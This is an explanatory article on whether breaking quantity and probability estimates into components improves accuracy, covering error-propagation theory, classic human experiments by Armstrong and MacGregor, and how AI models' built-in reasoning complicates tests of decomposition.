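# Does breaking a judgment into parts make AI-assisted estimates more accurate?

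## What it means to break an estimate into parts

People can estimate a number they cannot look up in two ways. They can answer the whole question at once, which researchers call a direct, "global" or "holistic" judgment. Or they can split the question into components, judge each one and combine the results, which is called decomposition. Business forecasters, intelligence analysts and charity evaluators use decomposition, and developers now build it into systems that run on AI models. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how often it makes estimates more accurate.

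Take the number of car accidents in the United States in a year. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, put this question to volunteers and took 24.1 million as the correct answer. Someone answering directly might say 1 million, which sounds like a great many accidents. Someone using decomposition might start from things closer to everyday experience. About 260 million people lived in the country at the time. Perhaps 70% of them drove, and perhaps a driver had an accident once in ten years, or 0.1 a year. Many accidents involve two drivers, so counting by driver counts those accidents twice; 0.6 accidents per driver involved is a rough correction. The estimate is then

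260 million × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 10.9 million.

All of these guesses, including the direct one, are illustrations and do not come from the experiment. The product is much closer to the truth than the direct guess, but that is because the component guesses were sensible. If the same person had guessed one accident per driver every hundred years, the product would have been 1.1 million, hardly better than the direct guess.

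In 1968 Howard Raiffa, a founder of decision analysis, described decomposition as the spirit of that discipline. In a chapter for intelligence analysts, the CIA (1999) reprinted his advice to "divide and conquer", think clearly about the simpler problems, and then "paste these analyses together with a logical glue". The chapter recommends this because working memory is limited. Few people can multiply 46 by 78 in their heads, but almost anyone can do it on paper, where they can still see each step while working on the next. Estimators can combine the parts in several ways, and the method they choose affects which errors can occur.

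### Four forms of decomposition

The car accident estimate is an example of multiplicative decomposition, in which the answer is a product of quantities. A standard business example is a sales forecast that multiplies market size by the company's market share. The components usually have different units (people, accidents per driver, a percentage). An error in any one of them changes the answer by the same proportion, so doubling one component doubles the answer.

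A company can also forecast sales by adding up forecasts for its northern, western and central regions. This is a sum over segments, so every component has the same unit as the answer, and an error in a small segment has little effect on the total. If a region accounts for 5% of sales, doubling its figure raises the total by only 5%. Researchers differ on whether to call this decomposition. MacGregor and Armstrong use the word only for products and call sums segmentation or disaggregation. A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, excerpted in the online forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, uses it for both. The broader usage is more convenient for discussing AI models, because developers split questions in many different ways.

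Forecasters who want the probability of an event often list the steps that must all happen first and multiply their probabilities. For three steps A, B and C the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose a town plans to open a bridge by the end of next year. A forecaster puts the chance that the council approves the money at 0.8, the chance that the builders finish on time, given the money, at 0.5, and the chance that the bridge passes inspection, given that it is finished, at 0.9. Multiplying these gives a 0.36 chance that the bridge opens on time. The forecaster has to judge the builders' chances assuming the money has been approved, and in that case other conditions may also favor the builders. Multiplying unconditional probabilities gives the right answer only when the steps are independent. The list of steps must also be complete, so that the bridge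 opens on time if and only if every step happens. If the town could open the bridge with private money after the council refused, the product would be too low because it leaves out that possibility.

Scores on criteria are a looser case. The CIA chapter shows how to choose between three cars by dividing 100% of importance among attributes such as price and styling, then sharing out ten points among the cars on each attribute. A buyer who gives price 50%, safety 30% and styling 20%, and who awards one car 2, 5 and 4 points on them, arrives at

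0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.3.

The buyer picks the car with the highest total. The arithmetic is as definite as in the accident example, but no reference book lists the correct answer. The weights express what the buyer cares about, so a spouse with different weights can reach a different result without making an error.

Much grading by AI models is now per-criterion, meaning that the judge assesses each criterion separately. *Prosa* (2026) tests how well AI models answer real users' chats in Brazilian Portuguese. An AI judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score from 0 to 100. Under holistic grading, the judge would weigh all the reply's qualities at once and give a single number.

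### Fixed rules and fresh judgments

In each of these examples, a formula, the combination rule, determines the answer once the estimator has values for the components. People often split the question and think about the parts, but then use them to make an overall judgment instead of applying a formula. This is also called breaking an estimate into parts.

Benjamin Franklin described a version of this in a 1772 letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley, which the CIA chapter also reprints. Franklin divided a sheet of paper into two columns, pro and con, and filled them in over three or four days. He then struck out reasons that balanced, such as one pro against one con of equal weight or one pro against two lighter cons, until he could see which side was stronger. This resembles a fixed rule, but Franklin conceded that reasons do not have the precision of algebraic quantities. The exercise was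 valuable because it put "the whole" on the page before he decided.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern counterpart. For each question about a future event, an AI agent (a model that can search the web and act in several steps) wrote three to five subquestions whose answers would be informative about the main one. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, then received those forecasts, the research behind them, and the research on the main question, and produced the final probability. No formula connected the subforecasts to that probability, so Gemini 3 Pro could rely on them heavily or ignore them.

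When a fixed rule combines the parts, a bad component damages the answer even if the result looks absurd, but anyone can trace the error to its source. A person or model making a fresh judgment can discount a bad component, but can just as easily discount a good one, and no one can tell afterwards how much each part counted. Fresh judgments also make experiments harder to interpret. If a model's final forecast improves after it works through five subquestions, the improvement may come from the splitting or from the extra research.

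Every procedure involves three jobs, each done by a person or a computer: choosing the components, judging them, and combining them. MacGregor and Armstrong chose the components for their volunteers, who supplied the numbers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested language models on Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate roughly. In one arm of the study, the model listed the factors and their values, and a program multiplied the values. In the forecasting system of Bosse and colleagues, AI models did all three jobs. People can also ask a chatbot for the components and estimate the numbers themselves, or choose the components and ask the chatbot for the numbers.

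An AI-assisted estimate is one in which an AI model does at least one of the three jobs. The AI's role can range from giving an analyst a single figure through a chatbot to running the whole process unsupervised. Evidence about one arrangement does not necessarily apply to another, since a model that chooses sensible components may still estimate them poorly.

### How researchers measure accuracy

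For quantities the simplest measure is the error ratio: the estimate divided by the true value, or the reverse, whichever is at least 1. In the car accident example,

direct: 24.1 ÷ 1 = 24.1; decomposed: 24.1 ÷ 10.9 = 2.2.

A perfect estimate has an error ratio of 1. An estimate twice the true value and an estimate half the true value both have an error ratio of 2. This equal treatment makes the ratio suitable for questions where people may be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Percentage error treats the two unequally, since an underestimate of a positive quantity cannot be off by more than 100%, while an overestimate can. However, the error ratio does not show whether the estimate was too high or too low.

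Researchers who work with very wide errors often take the base-10 logarithm of the ratio and report the error in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten:

direct: log₁₀ 24.1 = 1.38 OOM; decomposed: log₁₀ 2.2 = 0.34 OOM.

An error of 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of about two. Fortuna and Bertalanič count an answer as correct to the order of magnitude if it falls within 0.5 OOM of the truth, a factor of about 3.2 either way, and as catastrophic if it misses by more than 2 OOM, a factor of 100. The decomposed estimate of car accidents is correct by this standard, even though it is off by more than 13 million. Whether an estimate is accurate enough depends on its use, and an insurer would find this one worthless.

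Probabilities need a different measure, because the event either happens or does not. The usual choice is the Brier score. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, write it as

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ the forecast for question i, and oᵢ the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For the bridge forecast of 0.36,

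no opening: (0.36 − 0)² = 0.13; opening: (0.36 − 1)² = 0.41.

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. A single question reveals very little about a forecaster's accuracy, since a forecast of 0.36 is compatible with either outcome. Bosse and colleagues point out that distinguishing a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorly calibrated 60% one requires outcomes on many questions. A small difference in Brier score between two methods on a few dozen questions may therefore be luck.

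Graded work has neither an almanac figure nor an outcome, so researchers usually compare an AI grader with human graders. If the two give the same mark to 85 essays out of 100,

agreement = 85 ÷ 100 = 85%.

If the humans passed 80 of the 100 essays, a grader that passed every essay without reading it would agree with them 80% of the time. Agreement also depends on the standard behind the reference marks. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked AI judges whether a reference text supported an answer fully, partially or not at all, and mechanically constructed most of the labels the judges were scored against. For two of the three question sets, the partially supported answers contained half of the items in the reference. Everything in such an answer can be true, so a judge that tolerates omissions will mark it as fully supported and lose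 points. Agreement here measures how closely the judge follows a strict rule about completeness.

### What counts as a direct answer from an AI model

To test decomposition, researchers need to compare it with direct estimates, made without breaking the question into parts. This is somewhat difficult even with people, because a volunteer asked to guess the number of car accidents directly may think about the number of drivers first. It is a serious problem with language models, which often reason in steps without being asked.

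At first, users had to ask models to reason step by step. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced the technique of showing a model worked examples so that it would write out intermediate steps before answering, and listed splitting multi-step problems into parts among its advantages. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning into the models. OpenAI says in its documentation that its reasoning models use hidden tokens (units of text) for "breaking down the prompt" before they respond. As of November 2026, users cannot set the reasoning effort to "none" for GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol.

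The same holds for several of Anthropic's current models. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, users cannot switch thinking off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, among others, and can see at most a summary of it, written by a different model. The amount of thinking also varies with the request, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, so two questions in the same "direct" condition may get very different amounts. Without a complete record of the thinking, a researcher who asks such a model for one number cannot rule out that it multiplied four factors to get it.

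Experiments with older or smaller models have a milder form of the problem. The control prompt that Schoenegger and colleagues used asks for a probability between 0% and 100% in a set format. It does not forbid reasoning, and the models could write up to 2,000 tokens. The chain-of-thought prompt adds an instruction to work step by step and explain the reasoning. Fortuna and Bertalanič disabled their models' thinking modes, but their prompts asked for explicit reasoning. One of those prompts told the model to reason step by step but to write the final number before the rationale, so the written steps could not have guided the number. Zhang did tell the holistic judge not to break the answer up, but noted that this instruction constrains "what the judge writes, not what it computes".

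Most studies of AI models compare decomposition imposed by the researcher with whatever the model does by default. If the two conditions score alike, splitting the question may not help, or the model may already have been splitting it. Researchers can control the decomposed condition more tightly by sending each subquestion to a separate model call that cannot see the reasoning in the others. They still can't be sure whether a model asked the whole question directly is splitting it on its own, and this is less certain with the newest models than with those from 2022.

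## Theory: when the parts' combined error is smaller than the error of the whole

An estimate made by multiplying components together combines the errors in all of them. Decomposition therefore improves accuracy only if the components are so much easier to judge than the whole that their combined error is smaller than the error of a direct estimate. How much easier they must be depends on how many there are and whether their errors tend to go in the same direction. This applies to both people and AI models.

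### How errors combine in a product

Suppose the true answer T is the product of k quantities t₁, t₂, …, tₖ, and an estimator guesses x₁, x₂, …, xₖ for them. Dividing the estimate by the truth gives

estimate ÷ T = (x₁ ÷ t₁) × (x₂ ÷ t₂) × … × (xₖ ÷ tₖ).

Logarithms turn this product into a sum. If eᵢ = log₁₀(xᵢ ÷ tᵢ) is the error in component i, the error in the answer is

E = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ.

These errors are in orders of magnitude and, unlike the error ratio, they can be positive or negative. If the estimate of one component is twice the true value (+0.3) and the estimate of another is half the true value (−0.3), the errors cancel exactly.

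Errors rarely cancel so neatly, so what matters is the typical size of E. Let s be the spread of a component's error, meaning its standard deviation across many estimators or many similar questions. The variance is the square of the spread. To find the variance of a sum, according to the textbook chapter *Regression with Measurement Error*, one takes the covariance of every term with every term, itself included, and adds them all up. For k components there are k × k pairings. In k of these a component meets itself, and the covariance is s². In the other k(k − 1) it meets a different component, and the covariance is r × s², where r is the correlation between the two errors. The total is

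variance of E = k s² + k(k − 1) r s² = k s² (1 + (k − 1) r).

In this version, every component has the same spread and every pair has the same correlation. When spreads differ and the errors are independent, the variances add, and the component with the largest spread contributes most to the total. Three components with spreads of 0.1 OOM and one with a spread of 0.9 OOM give a combined spread of √(0.03 + 0.81) = 0.92 OOM. Perfect knowledge of the three easy components would lower that only to 0.90 OOM, so an analyst with extra time should work on the hard one.

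Estimates can also be biased, which variance does not measure. If people tend to guess each of k components too low by b orders of magnitude, the answer will be too low by k × b orders of magnitude. Four components that are each 20% too low give an answer 59% below the truth (0.8⁴ = 0.41). MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of two components that are each 20% too high, which make the answer 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), and warn that errors in the same direction can be "explosive". In log terms, the mean squared error of the answer is the variance plus the square of this accumulated bias. These results apply to the logarithm of the estimate, and so to its median. The mean of a product behaves differently, which matters for cost-effectiveness models.

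### Four components against one direct judgment

Suppose that direct judgments of some quantity are right on average but have a spread of 1 OOM. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the answers are within a factor of ten of the truth. An analyst splits the quantity into four components, each with a spread of 0.4 OOM, a factor of 2.5. The combined spread is

independent errors: √(4 × 0.4²) = √0.64 = 0.80 OOM;

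correlation of 0.3: √(0.64 × (1 + 3 × 0.3)) = √1.216 = 1.10 OOM.

With independent errors the typical miss shrinks from a factor of 10 to a factor of 6.3, and decomposition wins. With a correlation of 0.3 it grows to a factor of nearly 13, and decomposition loses, although each component guess is exactly as good as before. The two methods break even when

0.64 × (1 + 3r) = 1, so r = 0.19.

For a direct judgment with spread S, the break-even correlation is in general

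r = (S² ÷ (k s²) − 1) ÷ (k − 1).

A correlation of 0.19 is quite low. Suppose that each component error has two sources, a personal tendency to guess high or low on everything and an independent slip. The correlation is then the share of the variance that comes from the personal tendency. In this example, 19% of 0.16 is 0.03, which corresponds to a spread of 0.17 OOM, or a factor of about 1.5. A personal tendency of that size would cancel the whole advantage of splitting the question into four much easier components.

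MacGregor and Armstrong suggest using different experts or sources for different parts, which should lower the correlation between the parts' errors. They also point out that in practical problems one could use the actual value of a component, such as the US population. A component with a known value has no error, so it also has no error to correlate with the others. At a correlation of 0.3, looking up one of the four components leaves a spread of √(3 × 0.16 × 1.6) = 0.88 OOM, which again makes decomposition more accurate than estimating the whole directly.

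The table applies the formula to find the largest spread each component can have, in orders of magnitude (OOM), for the product to match a direct judgment with a spread of 1 OOM.

| Number of components | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Splitting an estimate further helps only if the new components are sufficiently easier to estimate. If the components' errors have a correlation of 0.2, an analyst who goes from four components to eight has to estimate each to within a factor of about 1.7, instead of 2.5, to keep the same overall accuracy. This is more likely when a component splits naturally into things people know well. If the pieces are as obscure as the original, splitting makes the answer worse.

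### MacGregor and Armstrong's three conditions

MacGregor and Armstrong set out three conditions for successful decomposition before running their experiments. The target should be difficult to estimate, the relative error in each part should be smaller than the error in the target, and the errors in the parts should not have strong positive correlations. In the formula, these conditions correspond to a large S, a small s and a small r. In the experiments, decomposition helped mainly with extreme and uncertain quantities.

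The formula is stricter than the conditions as worded, because components can each be easier to estimate than the target and still give a worse combined estimate. If errors are independent, each component's spread s must be below S/√k, where S is the spread of a direct judgment and k is the number of components. For example, four independent components with spreads of 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) give a combined spread of 1.2 OOM, which is worse than a direct judgment with a spread of 1 OOM.

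Two of the experimental questions illustrate the difference. For the yearly number of Argentine immigrants to the United States, each part was as uncertain as the target, judging by how far people disagreed. When this happens, combining k independent parts makes the answer √k times as uncertain as a direct estimate, and positive correlation between the parts increases the uncertainty further. The middle half of the estimates spanned 1.00 orders of magnitude for direct estimates and 2.14 for decomposed ones. World wheat production met all three conditions, and the range shrank from 3.30 orders of magnitude to 0.89.

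MacGregor and Armstrong also expected gains on very large numbers because direct judgments of them may be biased. Someone with no feeling for billions may give a more "reasonable" number that is far too small. Suppose the direct judgments in the example are on average 1 OOM too low, in addition to their spread of 1 OOM. Their typical error (the root of the mean squared error) is then √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 OOM. If the four components have a correlation of 0.3 and are each 0.1 OOM too low, the decomposed estimate has a typical error of √(1.216 + 0.4²) = 1.17 OOM, so it is more accurate even though its spread is wider. But if the components are each 0.25 OOM too low, their biases add up to the full 1 OOM, and the decomposed estimate is less accurate, with a typical error of 1.49 OOM. The gain depends on components that don't share the bias in the whole, and a component in the hundreds of millions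 may share it.

MacGregor and Armstrong note that negatively correlated errors would be even better, because they offset one another. However, an estimator who adjusts the last component until the product looks plausible will also produce negatively correlated errors, and the product will then only repeat the estimator's direct judgment.

The warning about positive correlation also applies only to components that the estimator multiplies. Dividing by a component reverses the sign of its error. Someone might estimate a city's school spending per pupil by dividing total spending by the number of pupils. If they think the city is smaller than it is and guess both numbers at half their true values, the errors cancel and the estimate is right. For a quotient of two equally uncertain quantities, the variance is 2s²(1 − r), so a positive correlation reduces it.

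### Sums and averages

An error in one part of a decomposed estimate may offset an error in another, which is a good argument for decomposing sums and averages but a much weaker one for products. MacGregor and Armstrong observe that people often consider decomposition safe for this reason. Errors in a product do partly cancel, so four independent errors of 0.4 orders of magnitude combine to 0.8 rather than 1.6, but the total is still twice as large as any one of them. A product can beat a direct judgment only because its parts are easier to estimate, and cancellation just limits the error added by having several parts.

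In a sum, the relative error of the total can be smaller than that of any part. If a company forecasts sales in four regions of equal size, with an independent error of 10% in each, the combined error is twice the error in one region, but the total is four times as large, so the relative error is 5%. Multiplying four factors with independent errors of 10% each gives an error of about 20%. If every estimate is 10% too high, the sum is also 10% too high, but the product is 46% too high (1.1⁴ = 1.46).

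The advantage shrinks when one part makes up most of the total. If one region accounts for 70% of sales and three others for 10% each, independent errors of 10% in each region produce an error of 7.2% in the total. The advantage can disappear when one part is subtracted from another. For a firm with revenue of $100 million and costs of $90 million, independent errors of 10% in both produce an error of $13.5 million in a profit of $10 million.

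Averaging several estimates of the same quantity follows the same pattern. The variance of an average is

s² (1 + (k − 1) r) ÷ k,

which is the variance of the product's log error divided by k². When the errors are perfectly correlated the average is as uncertain as a single estimate, and otherwise it is less uncertain. Adding more estimates can't lower its spread below s × √r, however, because the shared part of the error does not average out. AI models have an error of this kind, the item-level error, which a model repeats each time it answers the same question.

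Weighted scores, such as the scores for cars in the previous section, are also averages. Ravinder and Kleinmuntz, in *Random error in additive decompositions of multiattribute utility*, studied how random inconsistency in the separate judgments affects these scores. Cho (1992), in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, examined how the number of attributes affects the variance of a weighted score. In most cases, adding attributes reduced the variance, but each addition reduced it less than the one before.

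Cho then had people score six hypothetical jobs twice, two weeks apart, using anywhere from one overall rating to twelve specific attributes. With more attributes, people's scores differed less between the sessions, again with diminishing returns, but the correlation between the two sets of scores did not change significantly. There was thus no clear gain in the consistency of the ranking, which is what someone choosing a job needs. A possible explanation is that averaging over many attributes also pulls the jobs' scores closer together, so even a smaller error can swap two jobs in the ranking.

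### Splitting a probability by background events

The bridge forecast in the previous section multiplied the probabilities of three necessary steps. Decision analysts often split a probability in another way, by asking how likely the event is under each of several background conditions. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a mild winter at 0.6, the chance that the bridge opens on time after a mild winter at 0.5, and the chance after a harsh one at 0.15. The law of total probability gives

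P(opens) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.36.

This is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so its errors behave much more like an average's than a product's.

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived the random error of a decomposed probability from the characteristics of its component judgments. They used a measurement model from psychometrics, the study of mental testing. Models of this type treat a stated probability as a stable underlying value plus a random error that averages zero. In the simplest case, the errors in different judgments are independent. The researchers expressed the benefit of decomposition as the percentage change in error compared with a direct assessment.

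The bridge shows how a calculation of this kind goes. Let all the forecaster's probabilities, including a direct one, have a random error of 0.10. An error in the mild-winter forecast counts with weight 0.6, and an error in the harsh-winter forecast with weight 0.4. An error in the chance of a mild winter counts with weight 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, because raising the probability of one winter lowers that of the other, and only the gap between the two forecasts matters. Leaving out a negligible term, the error is

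√(0.6² + 0.4² + 0.35²) × 0.10 = 0.08,

a reduction of 20% compared with the direct assessment. None of the component judgments was more precise than the direct one. If the forecaster knew the probabilities of the background events, and those events were equally likely, the components could even be less precise. With four such events and independent errors, the conditional probabilities could each have twice the error of a direct judgment before decomposition lost its advantage. In a product of four components, each log error would have to be at most half that of the direct judgment.

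In practice the forecaster must judge the background events too, and this limits the gain. Suppose the bridge is certain to open after a mild winter and certain not to after a harsh one. The chance that it opens is then the chance of a mild winter, so the forecaster has replaced one hard question with another, and any error in judging the winter becomes an equal error in the answer. If the winter makes no difference, errors about the weather are harmless, but the forecaster has only judged the same probability twice and averaged the results.

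Andradóttir and Bier (1998), in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*, modeled this trade-off. In their model, the choice of background events affects both the conditional estimates and the uncertainty around them. When the forecaster knows the probabilities of the background events reasonably precisely, the results match the conventional advice to pick informative events. They also resemble the theory of stratified sampling, in which a pollster gets a more precise result by dividing voters into groups that differ from one another but whose members are alike, provided the sizes of the groups are known.

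Adding background events does not always make an estimate more accurate. Earlier analyses suggested that it would because they held the precision of the judgments constant as the number of events grew, and an average of more parts then has less error. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) calls that assumption unreasonable and, for some quantities, mathematically impossible. For example, twenty equally likely events have probabilities of 0.05 each, and a forecaster's guesses cannot scatter by 0.10 on both sides of 0.05 without going below zero. Once precision can vary with the number of events, decomposition never helps in some cases, always helps in others, and in others helps only near an optimal number of events.

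The psychometric model covers random error, or inconsistency, but a forecaster can be consistent and still wrong, for example by always giving 0.9 to events that happen half the time. In *Psychometric Investigations of Decomposition Methods in Subjective Probability Assessment*, Kleinmuntz therefore proposed experiments to estimate both systematic and random error. In two experiments described in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Their probabilities were more consistent and more accurate when they split each judgment by a related event than when they assessed the probability directly.

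A simulation by Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, is much weaker evidence, although it seems to show a far larger advantage. In it, a defender estimates how likely an attack is, either by judging this directly or by describing the attacker's preferences and expected chances of success and calculating what the attacker would do. The variance of the direct judgment was 0.056 and that of the calculated probability was 0.0000224, about 2,500 times smaller. But each calculated probability came from 10,000 random draws and had an expected value of 2/3, so sampling noise alone gives a variance of (2/3 × 1/3) ÷ 10,000 = 0.0000222, which is nearly all of the variance reported. More draws would have reduced it further without telling the defender anything more about the attacker. The comparison leaves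 out the error that matters here, which is that the defender may describe the attacker wrongly.

### Wrong parts and unknown correlations

All these formulas depend on the assumption that correct values for the components would produce the correct answer. In the car accident example, an estimator who left out the correction for double counting would get an answer 1.7 times too high even if every other guess were perfect, and the spreads and correlations would not reveal the error. Cho explicitly assumes that the analyst has chosen appropriate attributes and a proper rule for combining them. Mosleh and Bier (1992), in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, show with examples that estimates can be significantly inaccurate when the estimator chooses poorly how far to split a quantity, and note that the estimate also depends on how the parts are recombined.

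The spread of the components also depends on how the judgment is split. Goodwin and Wright, in a 1993 article cited in *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, point out that component judgments can be more complex or less familiar than the whole. Most shopkeepers could state last year's sales more accurately than the number of customers or the average purchase. Goodwin and Wright add that making more judgments can tire people, which would increase the error in the later ones.

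The correlation is the hardest of these quantities to know in advance, and it may not be zero. Cho cites an argument by Pitz, Heerboth and Sachs that people may judge the parts by the same mental processes as the whole, and so make the same kinds of error in both. A partial test is to have a group of people estimate the quantity both ways. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend comparing the range of the direct estimates with the range of the recombined estimates, and using direct judgment if its range is narrower. Each recombined estimate comes from one person's judgments, so the range of the recombined estimates reflects any correlation between errors that comes from individual biases, but not a bias that everyone shares. If the whole group believes that a country has half its actual population, their estimates can agree closely and all be wrong, and the mistake will show only on questions with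 known answers.

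## Experiments with people estimating quantities

Most experiments on estimating quantities use the same design. Researchers choose a number they can look up, then ask some people to estimate it directly and others to estimate its components. They multiply the component estimates and compare the error ratios of the two methods. Most of the evidence comes from three studies published between 1975 and 1994. MacGregor and Armstrong ran the last of these, and each had worked on one of the earlier two.

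### Tobacco, film and postcards

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) found little earlier evidence on decomposition when they set out to test it in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*. One exception was a 1972 study by Einhorn, in which decomposition predicted the survival time of patients with Hodgkin's disease better than overall judgments did. Armstrong and his colleagues gave 151 students at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania up to five problems. In each class, about half the students received the direct version and half the decomposed version.

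The problems were to estimate the number of families in the United States (57 million), students who dropped out of high school in 1969 (2.69 million), packs of Polaroid color film used in 1970 (51 million), pounds of tobacco produced in 1969 (1.8 billion), and postcards that Philadelphia high schools submitted in a contest to win a rock concert (66.5 million). For the postcards, students in the decomposed condition estimated four numbers: the population of metropolitan Philadelphia, the share of people in high school, the share of those students who took part, and the average number of cards each participant wrote. For the tobacco, they estimated fourteen numbers, including the share of people who chewed it and the number of cigars in a pound.

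The people who wrote the components did not know the correct answers. They chose parts that they thought students would know something about, and often used percentages. A percentage of a whole cannot exceed 100, which limits how much anyone can overestimate it. If the true share is 20%, the highest possible guess is five times the true value.

The table lists the median error ratios for three groups of about 50 students, with the direct version before the arrow and the decomposed version after it.

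| Problem | Group I | Group II | Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | not asked | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
| Dropouts | 5.3 → 2.2 | 5.4 → 2.3 | 5.9 → 6.0 |
| Polaroid film | 21.1 → 2.1 | 10.2 → 7.0 | 5.1 → 2.7 |
| Tobacco | 103.2 → 2.1 | 18.0 → 7.4 | 9.0 → 5.7 |
| Postcards | not asked | 831.3 → 147.8 | 351.0 → 184.7 |

Decomposition was significantly more accurate than direct estimation in nine of the 13 comparisons and slightly less accurate in only one. It also prevented many of the largest errors. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones.

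How much decomposition helped is less certain. Dividing each direct error ratio by the decomposed one gives a median gain of 1.9, so it typically cut the error ratio roughly in half. But the gain for tobacco was 49 in Group I, 2.4 in Group II and 1.6 in Group III. Most of this variation comes from the direct estimates, whose median error ratios ranged from 9 to 103 on nearly the same question.

Some of the benefit of decomposition may come from making people think for longer. The researchers told Group III to use the full 15 minutes, and its direct estimates for film, tobacco and postcards were the most accurate of any group's. This evidence is weak, because Group III also answered the questions in reverse order and with slightly different wording.

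Armstrong and colleagues also concluded that decomposition helps most where people know least. They based this on the difference between the two error ratios, which tends to be largest where the direct error is largest. The pattern still holds if gain is measured by the factor by which the error shrank, with a rank correlation between difficulty and gain of 0.9 in Group II and 0.8 in Group III. However, each correlation is based on only five problems.

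### The 1988 study and the reanalysis

MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring knowledge retrieval*, used 16 similar problems, such as estimating the value of the passenger cars Americans had imported the previous year. They also found that decomposition improved accuracy.

Before running a new experiment, MacGregor and Armstrong reanalyzed both studies to see which problems had produced the gains. They suspected that decomposition helped only with extreme and uncertain quantities. In the 1988 data, these two properties tended to go together. The more digits the correct answer had, the more people's estimates varied, with a correlation of about 0.75. They compared problems that had both properties, such as the number of cigarettes or the amount of mail, with problems that had neither, such as the number of physicians or marriages.

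| Type of problem | Study | Problems | Direct error ratio | Decomposed error ratio | Direct ÷ decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1988 | 5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary | 1975 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Extreme and uncertain | 1988 | 6 | 99.3 | 3.0 | 33 |
| Extreme and uncertain | 1975 | 3 | 18.0 | 5.7 | 3.2 |

Decomposition improved accuracy on all nine extreme and uncertain problems. On the six ordinary ones it made no overall difference.

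The gain of 33 in the 1988 data is for a group's average estimate, not a typical person's. For that study, MacGregor and Armstrong took the geometric mean of each group's estimates, which is an average on the log scale, and compared it with the truth. When some people guess too high and others too low, their errors largely cancel in the average, leaving mostly the error that people share. So the figure of 99.3 shows that people's direct estimates were badly wrong in the same direction, and decomposition removed most of this shared error. The 1975 figures, which come from individuals' errors, show a gain of about three.

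The reanalysis also leaves out the mixed cases. It covers 11 of the 16 problems from 1988 and four of the five from 1975. The missing 1975 problem was to estimate the number of families, an eight-digit number that students could already estimate to within a factor of 1.4. Decomposition hardly changed their accuracy. This suggests that decomposition helps with large numbers only when people are unsure about them.

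### Ten problems in 1994

For the new experiment, MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates. They randomly assigned each person to direct or decomposed estimation. Six of the ten problems had answers with seven or more digits, and the other four had answers with four or fewer. The error ratios below are geometric means across people, and a gain below 1 means decomposition made the estimates worse.

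| Problem | Correct answer | Direct | Decomposed | Gain (direct ÷ decomposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 0.1 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 0.5 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | 19.9 |
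| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50.2 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat produced in the world per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 |

Estimates improved on five of the six extreme problems and got worse on three of the four ordinary ones. The largest gain was on car accidents, where the error ratio fell from 93.33 to 1.86. The largest loss was on Argentine immigrants, where it rose from 4.89 to 46.77.

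Chance could explain about half of these differences. When MacGregor and Armstrong tested each problem separately, they found significant gains on car accidents, the area of the United States, wheat and the coin, and a significant loss only on Argentine immigrants. When they combined the problems of each type, the gain on extreme problems and the loss on ordinary ones were both significant, but they note that this analysis overstates the significance because the estimates were not fully independent.

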